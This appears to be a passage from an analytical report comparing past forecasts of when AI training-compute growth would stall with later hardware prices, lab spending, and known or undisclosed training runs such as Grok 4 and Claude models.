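Carey's dates stay within his own range when recalculated with actual hardware. He had allowed for computation per dollar to grow by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8 a year, and both estimates of the actual growth fall between those figures.

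Lohn and Musser's main date, which assumes constant prices, moves from June 2026 to between January and May 2027, a delay of 6 to 11 months. The new dates are still within the range they published. At constant prices, an amount equal to US GDP would have bought about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP on the crossing date. With actual hardware it would buy four to nine times as much, but the delay is short because compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows ninefold in less than a year.

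### Actual spending

Both forecasts allowed far more money for one training run than anyone is known to have spent, so the trend ends much earlier if the cost of the most expensive known run replaces their spending ceilings. Carey's $20 billion ceiling for a company is 50 times that record, and using the record instead moves his limit back to 2020. Lohn and Musser's starting model cost $450 million at the end of 2021, so the trend would have passed the record within three months.

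Anthropic's total compute budget is twice Carey's ceiling for a company, but using it in his forecast delays his date by only four or five months. Lohn and Musser's limit would come in late 2023 or early 2024, more than two years before the projected cost reaches GDP.

We can also keep the money fixed and ask how much compute it should have bought. Lohn and Musser's price was $450 per petaflop/s-day at full utilisation, so the calculation for Grok 4 is:

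- $800 million ÷ $450 = 1.8 million petaflop/s-days, or 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP
- At 40% utilisation: 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- If computation per dollar doubled every two years until mid-2025: 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Grok 4 used about eight times as much compute as the estimate that assumed constant prices, and 2.4 times as much as the estimate that assumed the fastest price improvement.

Carey's assumptions do better, mainly because his range is so wide. If AlphaGo Zero cost $10 million and Grok 4 cost $400 million, his rates give 2.5 × 10²⁵ to 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a run in July 2025, and the top of that range is slightly below the actual figure. But his $10 million also covered earlier trials. His $3 million estimate for the final run alone gives 8 × 10²⁵ to 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which includes the actual figure.

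### Slower growth of compute

Reducing compute growth to 4.2-fold a year has by far the largest effect. With actual hardware, it delays Carey's company date by about three years and the point where Lohn and Musser's projection crosses GDP by about five.

Replacing Lohn and Musser's hypothetical starting model with the trillion-parameter design they priced at $19.2 million moves the crossing again, to between early 2034 and autumn 2035, about when Heim expected it. Nobody trained that exact design either, but its cost was much closer to that of real models at the time.

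Carey's starting point, AlphaGo Zero, has a similar problem because it is an outlier that Epoch AI leaves out of its trend. From AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, training compute grew only 2.8-fold a year, doubling every eight months. At that rate and with actual hardware, training would reach Carey's $20 billion limit between 2028 and 2030.

Both forecasts were about the faster trend, so these later dates do not prove them wrong. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months from AlphaGo Zero onwards, a training run in July 2025 would have cost between $80 trillion and $220 trillion on the hardware that became available, more than twice US GDP. Carey was right that the trend could last at most until 2028, and Lohn and Musser were right that it would break within two or three years if it had not already.

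### Whether hardware, spending or the trend explains the gap

The case that forecasters misjudged hardware is strongest on how much compute a given budget could buy. At Lohn and Musser's constant prices, Grok 4's budget would have bought an eighth of the compute it actually used. Compute growing 4.2-fold a year would close that gap in 1.4 years. The error came from their reliance on 32-bit speeds, a problem that was already visible when they wrote.

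No likely improvement in chips could have sustained the trend the forecasts extrapolated. With spending growing 2.4-fold a year, computation per dollar would have had to grow 4.8-fold a year for compute to grow 11.5-fold. It actually grew 1.3-fold to 1.5-fold a year.

Spending is a more likely explanation for why growth stayed fast after the original trend ended. Epoch AI noted that if budgets grew only as fast as the economy, compute would take substantially longer than 20 months to double. With the hardware rates used here and 3% economic growth, it would take 19 to 28 months. But compute doubled about every six months between GPT-3 and Grok 4, and higher spending by labs accounted for most of the difference. After investors saw from ChatGPT how many people would use such models, Anthropic's yearly compute spending rose about 90-fold from $433 million in 2023.

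Still, it is hard to say that Carey or Lohn and Musser set their ceilings too low. Lohn and Musser thought it improbable that anyone would soon spend $13.25 billion, the cost of finding the Higgs boson, on a single model. The record amortised cost is about a thirtieth of that. The purchase price of the hardware may have passed it, though. GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million, and if purchase costs kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the hardware for the largest run passed $13.25 billion in spring 2026. Garfinkel's argument about disappointing returns looks weaker, because it is difficult to reconcile with a 90-fold rise in one company's budget.

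Growth in compute slowed long before money ran out, which is the strongest evidence that the extrapolated trend was too steep. Renting the compute to train GPT-3 would have cost $8.8 million, a tiny fraction of Carey's $20 billion, yet GPT-3 was already far below the trendline. Lohn and Musser nevertheless wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3.

Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that labs at first increased training compute quickly by adding GPUs to small clusters. It also suggests that beyond about 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to obtain. If so, the trend ended for practical reasons, closer to the problems with chip supply and parallel training that Lohn and Musser warned about than to the GDP calculation.

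The forecasts also addressed a steep trend. Absurd projected costs are a good reason to expect a growth rate to end, but a poor basis for predicting what will replace it. The actual growth of 4.2-fold a year is about a third of the rate Carey analysed and three times the Moore's law rate, to which he thought growth might return.

### Undisclosed runs and shared budgets

This analysis relies on training runs that outsiders know about. Labs usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, and the disclosures they do make suggest that the best models are not always the largest. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. In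 a discussion under backslashN's Shortform (2026), Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, in a note that Simon Willison quotes, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute in GPT-5's final training run than in GPT-4.5's, although the company's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. This evidence gives some support to Lohn and Musser's expectation that progress would come to depend more on algorithms, even though labs did not run short of money.

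Company budgets also cover much more than the final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million, or about 10% of its 2024 research compute budget, on the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models it never released. They put the share at 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. These are shares of spending. The final runs' share of operations was probably higher, because experiments keep chips less busy and so perform fewer operations per dollar.

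An older estimate gives final runs a much larger share of compute. Cottier and colleagues assume that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, with a median of 2.2. That method puts the hardware cost of GPT-4's whole development at $90 million. Their figure covers work on one model, while Denain and Wu count a company's entire research programme. Carey's $10 million for AlphaGo Zero also included earlier trials, so the $90 million is a fairer comparison for his forecast than the $40 million for GPT-4's final run.

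Staff costs widen the gap further. Cottier and his co-authors found that compensation for researchers and engineers, including equity, made up 29% to 49% of development costs for the four models they studied. None of the stall forecasts counted salaries separately, though Carey's ceilings came from research budgets that have to cover them.

Anthropic's $40 billion includes the cost of serving users as well as research, so it is a very generous ceiling for one training run. Still, a lab could make a final run much larger without raising its total spending. If OpenAI had spent its entire 2024 research compute budget on one run, that run could have used about ten times as much compute as all its final runs combined, which equals 1.6 years of growth at 4.2-fold a year.

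The growth rate depends on whether labs have secretly trained larger models. If nobody had trained a larger model than Grok 4 by December 2026, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown only 3.1-fold a year since GPT-3. If xAI had completed a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then, about what its Colossus 2 site could do in 100 days at its November 2026 size, the rate would be 4.4-fold. With actual hardware and Lohn and Musser's original starting cost, the cost of the largest training run would reach US GDP between late 2034 and 2037 at the slower rate, and in 2031 or 2032 at the faster rate.
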